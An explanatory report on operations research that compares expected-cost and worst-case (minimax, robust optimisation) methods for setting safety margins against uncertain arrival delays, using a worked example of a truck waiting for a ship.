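# Worst-case and expected-cost planning when arrival times are uncertain

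## The problem of choosing a safety margin for an unknown arrival

A safety margin is extra time that a planner allows in case something arrives late. Commuters add one when they leave home early, airlines build one into their timetables, and hauliers collecting cargo from a port leave one between the ship's scheduled arrival and the truck's departure. The planner must choose the length of the margin before knowing the arrival time. Too long a margin wastes time, and too short a margin can lead to a missed connection or a penalty. Choosing the length is a problem in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, and in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with scheduling, stock and transport.

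Planners who have probabilities often choose the margin with the lowest average cost, while those who distrust the probabilities or cannot get any often choose a margin that would be enough for the worst arrival they think possible. Adulyasak and Jaillet compare the two approaches for delivery vehicles with uncertain travel times in *Models and Algorithms for Stochastic and Robust Vehicle Routing with Deadlines*. They write that stochastic programming typically applies where known distributions describe the uncertainty, and robust optimisation where such distributions are hard to justify or estimate. They trace the robust approach to work that Scarf and others published in 1958 on how much stock to hold.

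### Terms

The arrival time is when the awaited thing arrives, and the delay, *d*, is the number of minutes from the scheduled time to the arrival time. A scenario is one possible arrival time, or one possible set of arrival times if several things have to arrive. A distribution assigns a probability to every scenario, and the probabilities add up to 1.

Some planners can estimate a distribution closely. *The value of reliability* (Fosgerau and Karlström, 2010) uses 24,271 minute-by-minute readings of average travel time on 11 kilometres of congested road leading into Copenhagen. A haulier whose ship has called at the port only a dozen times may have only rough probabilities for the scenarios, or none.

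In this report, the safety margin, *m*, is the reserve in minutes beyond the scheduled arrival. *Travel-Time Uncertainty, Departure Time Choice, and the Cost of the Morning Commute* (Noland and Small, 1995) calls this quantity the "head start" and notes that Polak uses "safety margin" for the head start minus the average delay.

The early cost, *e*, is the cost of each minute by which the margin proves too long. The late cost, *l*, is the cost of each minute by which it proves too short. Together they give C(*m*, *d*), the cost of a margin *m* when the delay turns out to be *d*:

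C(*m*, *d*) = *e* × (*m* − *d*) if *m* is at least *d*

C(*m*, *d*) = *l* × (*d* − *m*) if *m* is less than *d*

The graph of this cost against the margin *m* is a V that touches zero where *m* equals the delay. One side is usually steeper than the other.

The formula leaves out the harm caused by the delay itself. If a ship is an hour late, its cargo is an hour late under every plan, so that loss doesn't affect the choice of margin. Noland and Small include the cost of travel time as a separate term. They also add a lump sum for arriving late at all, 58 cents in their numerical examples, because an employer may dock pay for even a short delay. The formula here has no lump sum, so the cost of lateness starts at zero and grows by the minute.

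### The ship and the truck

A haulier books a truck to leave a port *m* minutes after a ship's scheduled arrival. The ship is either on time (*d* = 0) or 60 minutes late (*d* = 60), and the cargo is ready as soon as the ship arrives. If the ship arrives before the truck's departure time, the truck waits beside cargo it could already be carrying, and each minute of waiting costs *e* = 1 unit of currency. If the ship arrives after the departure time, each minute of the delay beyond *m* costs *l* = 4 units, which can be thought of as a penalty rate for keeping the truck and driver past the booked slot.

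The late scenario has probability *p*, and the haulier's estimate of *p* is 5%. That figure is an estimate and could be wrong.

For any margin between 0 and 60 minutes, the plan costs *m* if the ship is on time and 4 × (60 − *m*) if it is late. Each extra minute of margin therefore adds 1 to the cost if the ship is on time and subtracts 4 if it is late. Beyond 60 minutes, each extra minute adds 1 in both scenarios, so there is no reason to choose a longer margin.

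Real container ships are far less punctual than the one in the example. MundoMaritimo's *Sector portacontenedor* (2026) put the schedule reliability of container shipping at 24% for October 2026, the lowest since 2022, with delays averaging 6.4 days. For July, ITLN's *Asian port congestion drives sharp fall in vessel reliability* (2026) gave an average delay of 6 days among late vessels. The example uses one ship, two scenarios and small numbers so that readers can check the arithmetic in their heads.

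### Two objectives

Suppose there are *n* scenarios, with delays d₁ to dₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The expected-cost plan is the margin that minimises the probability-weighted average

p₁ C(*m*, d₁) + p₂ C(*m*, d₂) + … + pₙ C(*m*, dₙ),

or Σ pᵢ C(*m*, dᵢ) for short. For the truck this comes to (1 − *p*) × *m* + *p* × 4 × (60 − *m*).

The minimax plan is the margin that minimises the largest single cost,

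max over *i* of C(*m*, dᵢ).

For the truck, the worst-case cost is the greater of *m* and 4 × (60 − *m*). It does not depend on the probability *p*, so a planner who uses this objective needs only a list of the arrival times to guard against. The literature calls this list the uncertainty set, and here it contains two delays, 0 and 60 minutes.

*Stochastic Programming*, a set of lecture slides by Shapiro (2009), compares the two objectives in general form. Both start from the same cost function and the same set of values that the uncertain quantity might take. The worst-case planner takes the maximum of the cost over the set, while the stochastic planner places a known probability distribution on the set and, in the simplest case, takes the average. The objectives differ only in this operation, although the average requires an estimate of the probabilities and the maximum requires a decision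 about which delays to include. If the haulier includes a delay of 120 minutes, the minimax margin changes, however improbable that delay may be, but revising *p* from 5% to 10% has no effect on it.

### Full cover and minimax

People use "worst-case plan" to mean two things. A full-cover plan sets the margin equal to the longest delay in the uncertainty set, so it is never late. For the truck, that margin is *m* = 60. A minimax plan minimizes the largest cost, which usually means allowing a little lateness.

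The minimax margin follows from watching both costs as *m* grows. At *m* = 0 an on-time ship costs nothing and a late one costs 240. As the margin lengthens, the on-time cost climbs by 1 a minute and the late cost drops by 4 a minute, until at *m* = 60 they stand at 60 and 0. The late cost is the larger of the two until the lines cross, and after that the on-time cost is. The larger cost is therefore at its lowest exactly at the crossing, where

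*m* = 4 × (60 − *m*)

5*m* = 240

*m* = 48.

With a margin of 48 minutes, an on-time ship means 48 minutes of needless waiting at a cost of 1 per minute, and a late ship means a shortfall of 12 minutes at a cost of 4 per minute. The total is 48 in both scenarios. Shortening the margin to 47 minutes raises the late cost to 52, and lengthening it to 49 raises the on-time cost to 49, so either change increases the worst-case cost.

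The same steps work for any pair of prices. If the shortest delay is zero and the longest is D, the two extreme costs are equal when *e* × *m* = *l* × (D − *m*), which gives

*m* = D × *l* / (*e* + *l*).

For the truck the fraction is 4/5, which gives a margin of 48 minutes out of the hour. If waiting and lateness cost the same, the margin would be 30 minutes, halfway between the scenarios. If lateness cost 59 times as much as waiting, it would be 59 minutes. The minimax margin approaches full cover as the cost of lateness rises relative to the cost of waiting, but reaches it only if waiting costs nothing.

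Delays between the shortest and longest don't affect either plan. If the ship might also be 20 or 40 minutes late, those delays cost 28 and 8 at *m* = 48, compared with 48 at each extreme. The cost rises as the delay moves away from the margin in either direction, so the largest cost always occurs at the shortest or longest delay in the set.

The two worst-case plans are easy to confuse. Shapiro poses the minimax problem for a seller who knows only a lower and an upper bound on demand, but gives the full-cover answer, which is to order the upper bound whenever shortage costs more per unit than leftover stock. If leftovers cost anything, an order slightly below the upper bound has a lower maximum cost, by the same argument that reduces the truck's margin from 60 to 48. Full cover is convenient in practice because it requires knowing only the longest delay, not *e* or *l*.

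At *p* = 5%, the expected-cost plan has no margin. Its average cost is 12, compared with 48 for minimax and 57 for full cover, but its largest cost is 240, compared with 48 for minimax and 60 for full cover.

### What is special about time

Delays accumulate along a route or through a schedule. Suppose the cargo travels on two ships in succession, each of which has an independent 5% chance of adding 60 minutes. The total delay is then zero with probability 90.25%, one hour with probability 9.5%, and two hours with probability 0.25%. The two-hour scenario, despite its low probability, doubles the full-cover margin to 120 minutes and the minimax margin to 96. If the delays are not independent, and a storm that holds up either ship always holds up both, the probability of a two-hour delay rises to 5%. Adulyasak and Jaillet assume independent travel times along the legs of a route, but point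 out that a stochastic model built on sampled scenarios does not need this assumption, because the samples can include delays that occur together.

Earliness and lateness also tend to cost different amounts. Noland and Small use estimates for commuters that Small published in 1982, which put the cost of an hour of arriving early at $3.90, an hour of arriving late at $15.21 and an hour of travel at $6.40. The ratio of late cost to early cost is 3.9, very near the truck's 4, but it depends on the setting. For a hypothetical commuter on flexible hours, Noland and Small set both costs at $3.90 and drop the lump-sum penalty, so the cost curve is a V with equal arms.

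Finally, the planner often learns more about the arrival time before the arrival. A ship's crew revises the expected time during the voyage, and a storm forecast becomes more precise as the storm approaches. Decisions that the planner can still make after such news, or after the arrival itself, are called recourse. A haulier who could move the booking at noon, after hearing that the ship was late, would need less of a margin in the morning. Fosgerau and Karlström leave this possibility out of their model, in which the traveller learns nothing more by waiting. The truck example also leaves it out, because the haulier books once and cannot change the booking.

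### The link to stock ordering

A newspaper seller has to decide how many copies to buy before knowing how many customers will come. Leftover copies are worthless, and the seller loses a sale whenever a customer finds the stand empty. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. It appears to date from 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth worked out how much cash a bank should keep to meet random withdrawals by its depositors. Much of the theory of safety margins comes from this work on stock, because choosing how much time to allow for an uncertain arrival involves the same mathematics as choosing how much stock to hold.

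| Stock ordering | Arrival planning |
|---|---|
| Demand | Delay, *d* |
| Quantity ordered | Safety margin, *m* |
| Overage cost, for each unit left over | Early cost, *e* |
| Underage cost, for each unit short | Late cost, *l* |

The terms on the left are standard, and *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) defines overage and underage cost the same way. Some versions of the problem, including Shapiro's, also charge the seller for every unit ordered. The version in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) does not, and its cost function is C(*m*, *d*) written with different letters.

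Fosgerau and Karlström began with road travel and found that their scheduling problem has the same structure as choosing when to join a queue, stocking goods that deteriorate, and designing a product that must last for some minimum period under unknown use.

When the seller knows the distribution of demand, the order with the lowest expected cost depends on the ratio of the underage cost to the sum of the underage and overage costs, which *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) calls the critical ratio. With the truck's prices, this ratio is 4/5, the same fraction that fixed the minimax margin, which can confuse readers moving between the two literatures. In the minimax calculation, 4/5 is a share of the hour between the two scenarios, whereas in the newsvendor formula it is the probability that demand does not exceed the best order.

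A newspaper seller who runs out knows how many copies sold, but not how many more customers would have bought one. Statisticians call such data censored, and much recent newsvendor research deals with this problem. The haulier doesn't have it for ships that do arrive, because the port logs the arrival time even if the truck has already left.

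## The case for minimising expected cost

The newspaper seller chooses one quantity, but most planners choose many, and the best choice for each depends on the others. Dantzig (1955), in *Linear Programming Under Uncertainty*, gave a method for choosing them together when the planner has probabilities for what may happen, and E. M. L. Beale published a similar one the same year. Stochastic programming grew out of these papers and a few others from the mid-1950s. In 2004 *Management Science*, which first published Dantzig's paper, reprinted it as one of the ten most influential papers from the journal's first fifty years.

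*Linear Programming under Uncertainty* divides a plan into stages. The planner fixes the first-stage quantities, then chooses the rest once the uncertain demands are known. Dantzig assumed that every first-stage choice leaves some workable later choice. For the truck, the first stage is the booking. In the second stage, the haulier just pays for the waiting or the lateness and has nothing left to decide.

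In *Recent Advances in Linear Programming* (1955), a RAND Corporation paper, Dantzig argued against padding schedules. He described how schedulers put "plenty of fat" into a system by setting shipping, travel and production times well above actual needs, relying on the slack to absorb shocks. He saw no problem with this where capacity was ample or demands could wait, but wrote that where there were shortages, the resulting plan could be far from optimal. A truck that waits at the port for an hour as a precaution can't carry anything else during that hour.

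In *Methods of solution of linear programs under uncertainty*, Madansky (1961) described planners' three usual ways of coping with uncertainty: replacing each uncertain number with its average, replacing it with a pessimistic estimate, or using a two-stage programme. The following year, in *New Methods in Mathematical Programming*, Madansky called these the "expected-value", "fat" and "slack" solutions. The name "expected-value" is misleading, because a plan built on the average delay is usually not the plan with the lowest average cost.

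### Deriving the best margin

Suppose the ship's delay can take any value, and let F(*m*) be the probability that the delay is *m* minutes or less. The haulier has a margin of *m* in mind and is wondering whether to add one more minute. If the ship arrives within the margin, which has probability F(*m*), the extra minute is one more minute of waiting and costs *e*. If the ship arrives later than that, which has probability 1 − F(*m*), the extra minute removes a minute of lateness and saves *l*. Adding it lowers the average cost as long as

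*l* × (1 − F(*m*)) > *e* × F(*m*).

As the margin grows, F(*m*) rises, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The best margin, *m*\*, is the one at which the two sides are equal:

F(*m*\*) = *l* / (*l* + *e*).

The fraction on the right is the newsvendor's critical ratio, which many textbooks call the critical fractile. The best margin is the corresponding quantile of the delay, the number of minutes that the delay has that probability of not exceeding. With *e* = 1 and *l* = 4, the fraction is 0.8, so the haulier should book the truck for the 80th percentile of the delay. The truck will then be too early for one ship in five. A larger margin would reduce that proportion, but the extra waiting would cost more than the avoided lateness.

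The rule does not depend on how long the longest delays are. If the slowest tenth of ships became three days slower, the average cost would rise but the best margin would stay the same. The full-cover margin would grow by three days and the minimax margin by 2.4 days.

Some distributions have no longest delay, so no margin can cover every possible delay. *Notes on the Newsvendor Model*, from the University of Athens, includes an example with an exponential distribution, in which large values become steadily less probable but never impossible. With an overage cost of 2 and an underage cost of 6, the critical ratio is 0.75 and the best order is 1.39 times the average demand. At the truck's prices the multiple is 1.61, so the best margin for an average delay of 20 minutes would be about 32 minutes.

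If every delay between 0 and 60 minutes were equally likely, the 80th percentile would be 48 minutes, which is also the minimax margin. A haulier who books for 48 minutes therefore acts as if the delay were spread evenly over the hour, even if most ships in the port's records arrived on time.

When the delay can take only a few values, F may not equal the critical ratio at any of them. The general rule in the Athens notes is to take the smallest value at which F is at least the critical ratio. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare apply this rule to a shop that buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80 and marks any leftovers down to $40. Each leftover loses the shop $15 and each missed sale loses it $25 in profit, so the ratio is 25/(25 + 15), or 0.625. Demand is at most six with probability 0.45 and at most seven with probability 0.75, so the shop should order seven. An eighth ornament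 would have only a 25% chance of selling at full price and would lose $5 on average.

For the ship, F(0) is already 0.95, well past 0.8, so the best margin is zero.

Hospitals can use the same rule to decide whether to begin another operation near the end of a session. *Integrated Framework for Long-term Elective Surgery Management under Uncertainty* (2026) sets a higher cost for each unit of overtime than for each unit of unused time, then calculates how much time must remain for the team to go ahead. The higher overtime cost puts the critical ratio above one half, so the threshold is at or above the median length of the operation. *Service Time Window Design in Last-Mile Delivery* (2025) chooses the start and end of each customer's promised delivery window by minimising a cost under random travel times. In its model, a driver who arrives before the window opens starts work immediately,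 because waiting would use up time that might absorb later delays.

### What protection costs on average

With a 5% chance of a late ship, the three plans for the truck compare as follows.

| Margin | Cost if the ship is on time | Cost if the ship is late | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes (expected-cost plan) | 0 | 240 | 12 |
| 48 minutes (minimax plan) | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 60 minutes (full-cover plan) | 60 | 0 | 57 |

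The first average is 0.05 × 240 and the last is 0.95 × 60.

The worst-case plans do badly on this measure because the haulier has to pay for the margin before knowing whether the ship is late. Over 100 typical voyages, 95 ships are on time and 5 are late. Under full cover, the haulier pays 60 for each on-time ship, or 5,700 in total, to avoid five bills of 240, which come to 1,200. The minimax plan is cheaper but has the same weakness. On-time voyages account for 45.6 of its average cost of 48.

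These figures depend on the prices as well as the probability. If each late minute cost more than 19 times as much as an early one, the critical ratio would exceed 0.95 and full cover would have the lowest average cost. Expected-cost planning therefore allows a long margin when the planner expects to recover its cost.

### Solving problems with many arrivals

In *Recent Advances in Linear Programming*, Dantzig considered a cannery that ships from several factories to many warehouses without knowing how much each warehouse will sell. The expected cost of an allocation is a sum of curves, one for each warehouse, and each curve bends in only one direction. Dantzig replaced the slope of each curve with a series of steps, which turned the uncertain problem into an ordinary transport problem with a few extra limits. He reported that solving it took only slightly more work than ignoring the uncertainty.

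The shortcut works when the expected cost separates in this way. A delivery route is harder, because the delay at the fifth stop depends on what happened at the first four. The planner then needs scenarios that describe the whole route, and their number grows quickly. For example, twenty ships that can each be on time or late produce 1,048,576 combinations, and each additional ship doubles that.

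Stochastic programmers put all the scenarios into one joint model, weight the cost of each by its probability, and require the first-stage decision to be the same in every scenario. Shapiro calls this last requirement nonanticipativity, because it means the plan can't depend on information the planner won't have yet. Planning for each scenario separately and combining the answers doesn't solve the problem. For the truck, the separate answers are 0 and 60 minutes. Each costs nothing if its own scenario occurs, but together they don't settle what the haulier should book. Averaging them by probability gives 3 minutes, which costs more than no margin.

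If there are too many scenarios to list, the planner can use sample average approximation, which means drawing a random sample of N scenarios and solving the joint model for that sample, with a weight of 1/N on each draw. Probable scenarios still count for more because they are drawn more often. As Shapiro (2003) explains, the sample average approaches the true expected cost as N grows, but the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many draws. For the truck with no margin, 1,000 simulated voyages give an estimate of the average cost with a standard error of about 1.7, against a true value of 12. Reducing the standard error to 0.17 takes 100,000 voyages.

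Planners may be able to find a good plan by considering far fewer scenarios than exist. Shapiro's 2009 slides give an upper bound on the sample size needed to produce a nearly optimal plan with a chosen level of confidence. The bound rises in proportion to the number of decisions and to the square of the cost's variability relative to the permitted error, but it doesn't depend on the number of possible scenarios. Shapiro (2021), in *Topics in Stochastic Programming*, concludes that planners can solve certain kinds of two-stage problem with reasonable accuracy and effort even if there are infinitely many possible scenarios. Problems with a long series of decisions are much harder.

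The routing studies that Adulyasak and Jaillet review indicate the size of problem that researchers could solve by 2003. Verweij and colleagues solved tours of 22 stops with 1,000 scenarios. Kenyon and Morton solved a network of 28 points with 30 scenarios and estimated that their result was within 1% of the best possible cost.

A plan usually has a lower cost on the sample used to produce it than it will have in use, because the optimiser fits the plan to chance features of that sample. Planners therefore test it on fresh scenarios. In the 2009 slides, Shapiro estimates a finished plan's true cost by averaging it over a large sample. This is much quicker than finding the plan because it requires no optimisation.

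The planner can use the same bias to check how much better another plan could be. If the planner solves the problem for many independent samples, the average of the lowest costs found is at or below the true minimum, apart from sampling error. Suppose the haulier uses samples of ten voyages. About 60% of the samples contain no late ship, so their best plan appears to cost nothing, and the average across all samples is 11.6. Fresh scenarios put the cost of a zero margin at 12, so no other margin can improve on it by more than 0.4. *Block Scheduling in Two-stage Outpatient Clinics* (2025) uses repeated samples in this way to estimate the lowest expected cost of a clinic's appointment schedule, adding scenarios or repetitions until the estimate is precise enough.

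Critics of scenario methods point out that the future will almost never match any of the scenarios exactly, so a plan that lists a response to each scenario may have none for what actually happens. Shapiro takes this objection seriously for plans with many stages. One answer is to carry out only the first-stage decision, which is the same in every scenario, and solve the problem again when new information arrives.

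### The value of the stochastic solution

Planners can avoid handling a whole distribution by putting the average delay into an ordinary model and treating it as certain. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs*, called the resulting loss the value of the stochastic solution. It is the average cost of the plan built on average times minus the average cost of the plan that minimises expected cost, both calculated under the full distribution.

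The ship's average delay is 3 minutes, so a haulier who treats it as certain adds a 3-minute margin. That costs 3 on the 95% of voyages when the ship is on time and 4 × 57 = 228 on the rest, or 14.25 on average. The expected-cost plan costs 12, so the value of the stochastic solution is 2.25. The ship is never 3 minutes late, so the margin adds waiting on most voyages and covers little of the delay when the ship is an hour late.

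*A Stochastic Programming Approach to Surgery Scheduling under Parallel Processing Principle* (2021) examined ten simulated surgical schedules with uncertain times for operations, anaesthetic induction and preparing the room afterwards. Planning with the distributions of these times improved on planning with their averages by 5% to 10%. Dantzig had reported a saving of about 10% in expected costs for a hypothetical airline that he studied with Ferguson. In *The Allocation of Aircraft to Routes*, they assigned aircraft without knowing how many passengers would want to fly.

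The value of the stochastic solution can't be negative if the planner finds the true optimum, because the plan built on averages is one of the plans the optimiser could have chosen. It also assumes that the distribution is correct, so the surgical and airline results are evidence of how large the gain is when the probabilities are right. They are little help in choosing between expected-cost and worst-case planning, because the plan they use for comparison has no deliberate protection.

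### The argument from repetition

The simplest reason to minimise expected cost is that a planner who faces many arrivals pays close to the average. On a single voyage, a haulier with no margin has a 5% chance of paying more than under either worst-case plan. Over ten voyages, the total will be higher only if at least three ships are late, which has a probability of about 1.2%. Over a hundred voyages, at least 21 ships would have to be late, and the probability falls to about two in a hundred million.

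The voyages don't have to be identical. A company that makes hundreds of small scheduling decisions about different ships and roads can also expect good and bad luck to mostly cancel out, provided that no single decision dominates the total cost. The delays must be largely independent, as the figures above assume. If a strike closes the port for a month, all of that month's ships are late, and having many of them gives the haulier little protection.

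Shapiro's 2009 slides also appeal to repetition, justifying the use of expected cost when the same ordering decision recurs and the planner can estimate the distribution from past data. The argument is weaker for a planner who faces only one arrival or might not survive the first large loss.

### What the case assumes

A planner can't calculate expected cost without a usable distribution. In *Topics in Stochastic Programming*, Shapiro reports the criticism that in many applications it is unrealistic to assume anyone knows the distribution or can estimate it accurately. Sometimes there is no long-run frequency to estimate, as with a newly opened shipping route. But a rough estimate can be good enough. For example, the truck's best margin is zero whether the chance of a late ship is 5% or 10%.

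The planner must also put earliness and lateness on one scale. Dantzig faced this problem at RAND's computing laboratory, where one top-priority project took up all the machine time for many weeks. Other researchers had lost interest in their results by the time the laboratory ran their jobs. Dantzig and his colleagues replaced strict priority with a value for each hour of computing, which fell the longer a job waited, so the laboratory could weigh a delay to one project against a delay to another. Dantzig admitted that researchers really wanted finished jobs, and that valuing each hour was a way to keep the mathematics manageable. The truck's late cost of 4 a minute is a similar simplification.

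The best margin depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the haulier doesn't need to know either of them exactly. The formula also gives the ratio that a chosen margin implies. A margin that covers 95% of delays is best only if a late minute costs 19 times as much as an early one, and anyone who insists on that margin can ask whether the ratio is plausible. Covering every delay in a continuous range would require an infinite ratio.

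Finally, the average ignores how widely costs vary. A certain bill of 12 has the same expected cost as a 5% chance of a bill of 240. In Shapiro's slides, an investor who maximises expected wealth puts everything into the asset with the highest expected return, however risky it is. Shapiro then changes the objective so that a shortfall below a target counts for more than an equal gain above it. A haulier who would find one bill of 240 harder to bear than twenty bills of 12 could likewise give large bills extra weight before taking the average.

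## The case for planning against the worst arrival

Giving large bills extra weight still requires a probability for each bill. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule that needs no probabilities, which is to choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. Writers call this rule maximin when the outcomes are gains and minimax when they are costs. A biography from the University of St Andrews credits Wald with introducing the minimisation of maximum risk, although opinions differ on how much the idea owed to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann. Wald gave his fullest account in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950).

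Wald modelled the choice as a game against an opponent who sees the decision and then picks the most harmful scenario. If the haulier allowed no margin, the opponent would make the ship late, at a cost of 240. If the haulier chose full cover, the opponent would make the ship punctual, at a cost of 60. The minimax plan costs 48 whether the ship is late or punctual.

Its average cost is therefore 48 whatever the probability *p* of a late ship. The average is 240*p* with no margin and 60 × (1 − *p*) with full cover, and both equal 48 at *p* = 20%. Leaving no margin has the lowest average cost when *p* is below 20%, and full cover has the lowest when *p* is above 20%. A haulier who doesn't know *p* can guarantee an average of at most 48 only by choosing a 48-minute margin. In Wald's theory, *p* = 20% gives the least favourable distribution, the one for which the lowest achievable average is highest.

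The minimax rule can lead to a poor choice. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax statistical procedure*, it is useful when nobody has prior information about the unknown quantity, but a procedure with a higher worst-case cost is sometimes more reasonable. Suppose one booking costs 49 if the ship is late and 2 if it is on time, while another costs 48 either way. A planner using minimax would choose the second booking, which costs 1 less if the ship is late but 46 more if it is on time.

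### Reasons to distrust probabilities

In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski argue that stochastic planning depends on conditions that often fail. The uncertain quantity has to be random, and the planner has to know its distribution at least roughly and accept a guarantee that holds only with some probability. They think call centres meet these conditions. Calls arrive in large numbers, their timing is fairly easy to model, and "a small fraction of callers will wait too long" is a meaningful description of the service.

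Joint distributions are much harder to estimate. A port that logged the same twenty ships every day for a century would have only about 36,500 records to cover more than a million combinations. Planners make up for the missing data with assumptions, such as independence. Ben-Tal and colleagues object that it is usually very difficult to tell how errors in these assumptions affect the plan.

They also doubt that probabilities mean much to someone who takes a risk only once. A regular lottery player enters hundreds of draws over a lifetime and can appeal to the law of large numbers, but the same person has only one pension. Their argument applies even if the probabilities are correct, so better data would not remove the problem.

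Some requirements also leave no room for occasional failure. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, give the example of a chemical plant in which each stage uses material from the stage before. A plan that calls for more material than the earlier stage produced can stop the whole process. A truck that must catch the last ferry before a holiday faces a similar constraint. The haulier in the running example has more leeway, because each minute of lateness costs 4.

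### A promise with stated limits

With a margin of 60 minutes, the haulier can promise that no ship up to an hour late will keep the truck past its slot. With 48 minutes, it can promise that no ship up to an hour late will cost more than 48. A customer can rely on either promise without trusting the haulier's statistics. A single failure would prove the promise false, whereas one late ship wouldn't show whether an estimate of 5% was wrong.

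The guarantee no longer holds if the ship is more than an hour late. Ben-Tal and colleagues describe a design that is certain to survive if conditions vary by up to 15% but might fail at 15.1%. The truck's costs change more gradually. Full cover costs 4 if the ship is 61 minutes late. If it is two hours late, full cover costs 240 and the minimax plan costs 288. For problems where failure outside the limits could be sudden, Ben-Tal and colleagues offer an extended model that also restricts how fast results may worsen as conditions move further outside them.

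A planner who is uneasy about a limit can raise it, as a civil engineer might make a bar 20% or 50% thicker than the calculation requires. Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that stochastic models don't allow this precaution, because probabilities must add up to one, so making one scenario more probable makes others less so. But a stochastic planner can instead raise the late cost. If the haulier set it at 20 per minute instead of 4, the expected-cost margin would rise from zero to 60 minutes with no change to the probabilities.

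### When protection is nearly free

For the truck, the minimax plan raises the average cost from 12 to 48. But supporters of worst-case planning point to larger problems in which protecting against the worst case raises the average cost very little.

Ben-Tal and colleagues took the best solution for the stated data in PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, and tested it against errors of up to 0.1% in the coefficients of one constraint. In the worst case, the solution missed the required amount by about 450% of that amount. When the errors were random, the solution broke the constraint in half of 1,000 trials, and the average violation was 125%. PILOT4 belongs to a set of 90 problems, and in 13 of them errors of 0.01% caused violations of more than 50%. Protecting against errors of 0.1% raised the cost by less than 1% in every problem.

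Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found something similar for a bracket built from thin bars. The best design for the expected load was extremely weak against small forces from other directions. By their measure of stiffness, a force a tenth as large as the main load could bend it more than 3,000 times as much. A design that allowed for such forces was only 0.24% worse under the main load and almost entirely removed the weakness.

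Their explanation is that large problems often have many solutions that are almost equally good. An optimiser that ignores uncertainty tends to pick one at the edge of this group, where a small error does great harm, while a worst-case model picks one from the interior. The haulier has no such group to choose from, because there is only one decision to make and every minute of margin costs money if the ship is on time. Both examples also compare worst-case plans with plans that ignore uncertainty. An expected-cost planner who accounted for the same errors would probably avoid these failures too.

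### From Soyster to solvable models

Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973) brought worst-case protection into linear programming. Each activity has a set of possible resource needs, and a plan is acceptable only if the available resources are enough for every combination of needs from those sets. If each leg of a delivery route has its own range of travel times, the worst case is that every leg takes its longest time. The planner can solve an ordinary model using those times as if they were certain, and the resulting plan will work for any travel times within the ranges.

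Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call this the most conservative version of the approach. Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two publications on the subject in the two decades after it was introduced, before several groups revived it around 1997.

Worst-case planning revived partly for computational reasons. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that a planner can add worst-case protection to a linear programme and still solve it efficiently, provided that the uncertainty set is convex (it has no holes or dents) and has a manageable description. They note that limits on the probability of failure can be harder to work with. Even if the errors are independent and evenly spread, calculating the probability that their weighted sum exceeds a limit is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Simulation can estimate this probability, but they consider it impractical if the permitted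 probability is about one in 10,000 or less, because it needs too many samples.

Expected-cost planning can often work with a moderate sample of scenarios, which reduces the computational advantage of worst-case planning. That advantage also shrinks when a plan includes yes-or-no choices, such as which ship collects which cargo, because many such problems are hard to solve even if every travel time is known.

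### A budget of uncertainty

Critics say that full cover is far too cautious for a long route, because it prepares for every leg to go as badly as possible on the same day. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) addresses this objection by letting the planner choose a number, Γ (capital gamma), called the budget of uncertainty. The plan then protects against all cases in which at most Γ legs take their full delay.

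Suppose leg *i* normally takes tᵢ minutes and can take up to Dᵢ minutes longer. Its actual time is

tᵢ + zᵢ Dᵢ, with zᵢ between 0 and 1,

where zᵢ is the share of the full delay that occurs. Full cover allows every zᵢ to equal 1. The budget adds the condition

z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ ≤ Γ.

If the budget Γ is a whole number, the route needs a margin equal to the sum of its Γ largest possible delays. Suppose a route has five legs with maximum delays of 40, 25, 10, 10 and 5 minutes. Full cover needs 90 minutes, while a budget of one needs 40 and a budget of two needs 65. The planner doesn't have to specify which legs will be late. The margin also covers partial delays. For example, a budget of two covers four legs that are each late by half their maximum delay.

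The budget consists of linear conditions, so a linear programme with a budget can be rewritten as a slightly larger linear programme. Ben-Tal and colleagues also study a ball-shaped set, which gives the same guarantee with a margin that is never larger and often smaller. They note that the ball produces a harder kind of optimisation problem, whereas planners can solve the budgeted version with ordinary commercial software.

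### How likely lateness is under a budget

More than Γ legs can be late, so a budget doesn't guarantee punctuality. For *n* legs, however, the probability of exceeding the margin is at most

exp(−Γ² / 2*n*),

where exp(*x*) means *e* (here the constant 2.718…, not the early cost) raised to the power *x*. The bound holds if the legs are independent, if no leg deviates from its normal time by more than its Dᵢ in either direction, and if deviations are symmetric, so that a leg is as likely to be early by any amount as late by the same amount. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that symmetry is not essential, as long as each deviation averages zero.

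The proof is short if every leg deviates by at most one minute. Let S be the total deviation and *s* any positive number.

1. S exceeds Γ exactly when exp(*s*S) exceeds exp(*s*Γ). A positive quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level, so the probability of lateness is at most the average of exp(*s*S) divided by exp(*s*Γ).
2. Because the legs are independent, the average of exp(*s*S) is the product of *n* averages, one for each leg. Each of these is at most exp(*s*²/2), for any deviation that averages zero and stays between −1 and 1.
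3. The probability is therefore at most exp(*ns*²/2 − *s*Γ). This is smallest at *s* = Γ/*n*, where it equals exp(−Γ²/2*n*).

On a route of 100 legs, each up to one minute early or late, full cover needs a margin of 100 minutes. With a margin of 30 minutes, the bound is exp(−900/200) = exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%. The table gives the bound for several margins, along with the exact probability when each leg is equally likely to be a full minute early or a full minute late.

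| Margin (= Γ) | Upper bound on the chance of lateness | Exact chance in the coin-toss case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 61% | 14% |
| 20 minutes | 14% | 1.8% |
| 30 minutes | 1.1% | 0.09% |
| 40 minutes | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| 100 minutes (full cover) | never late | never late |

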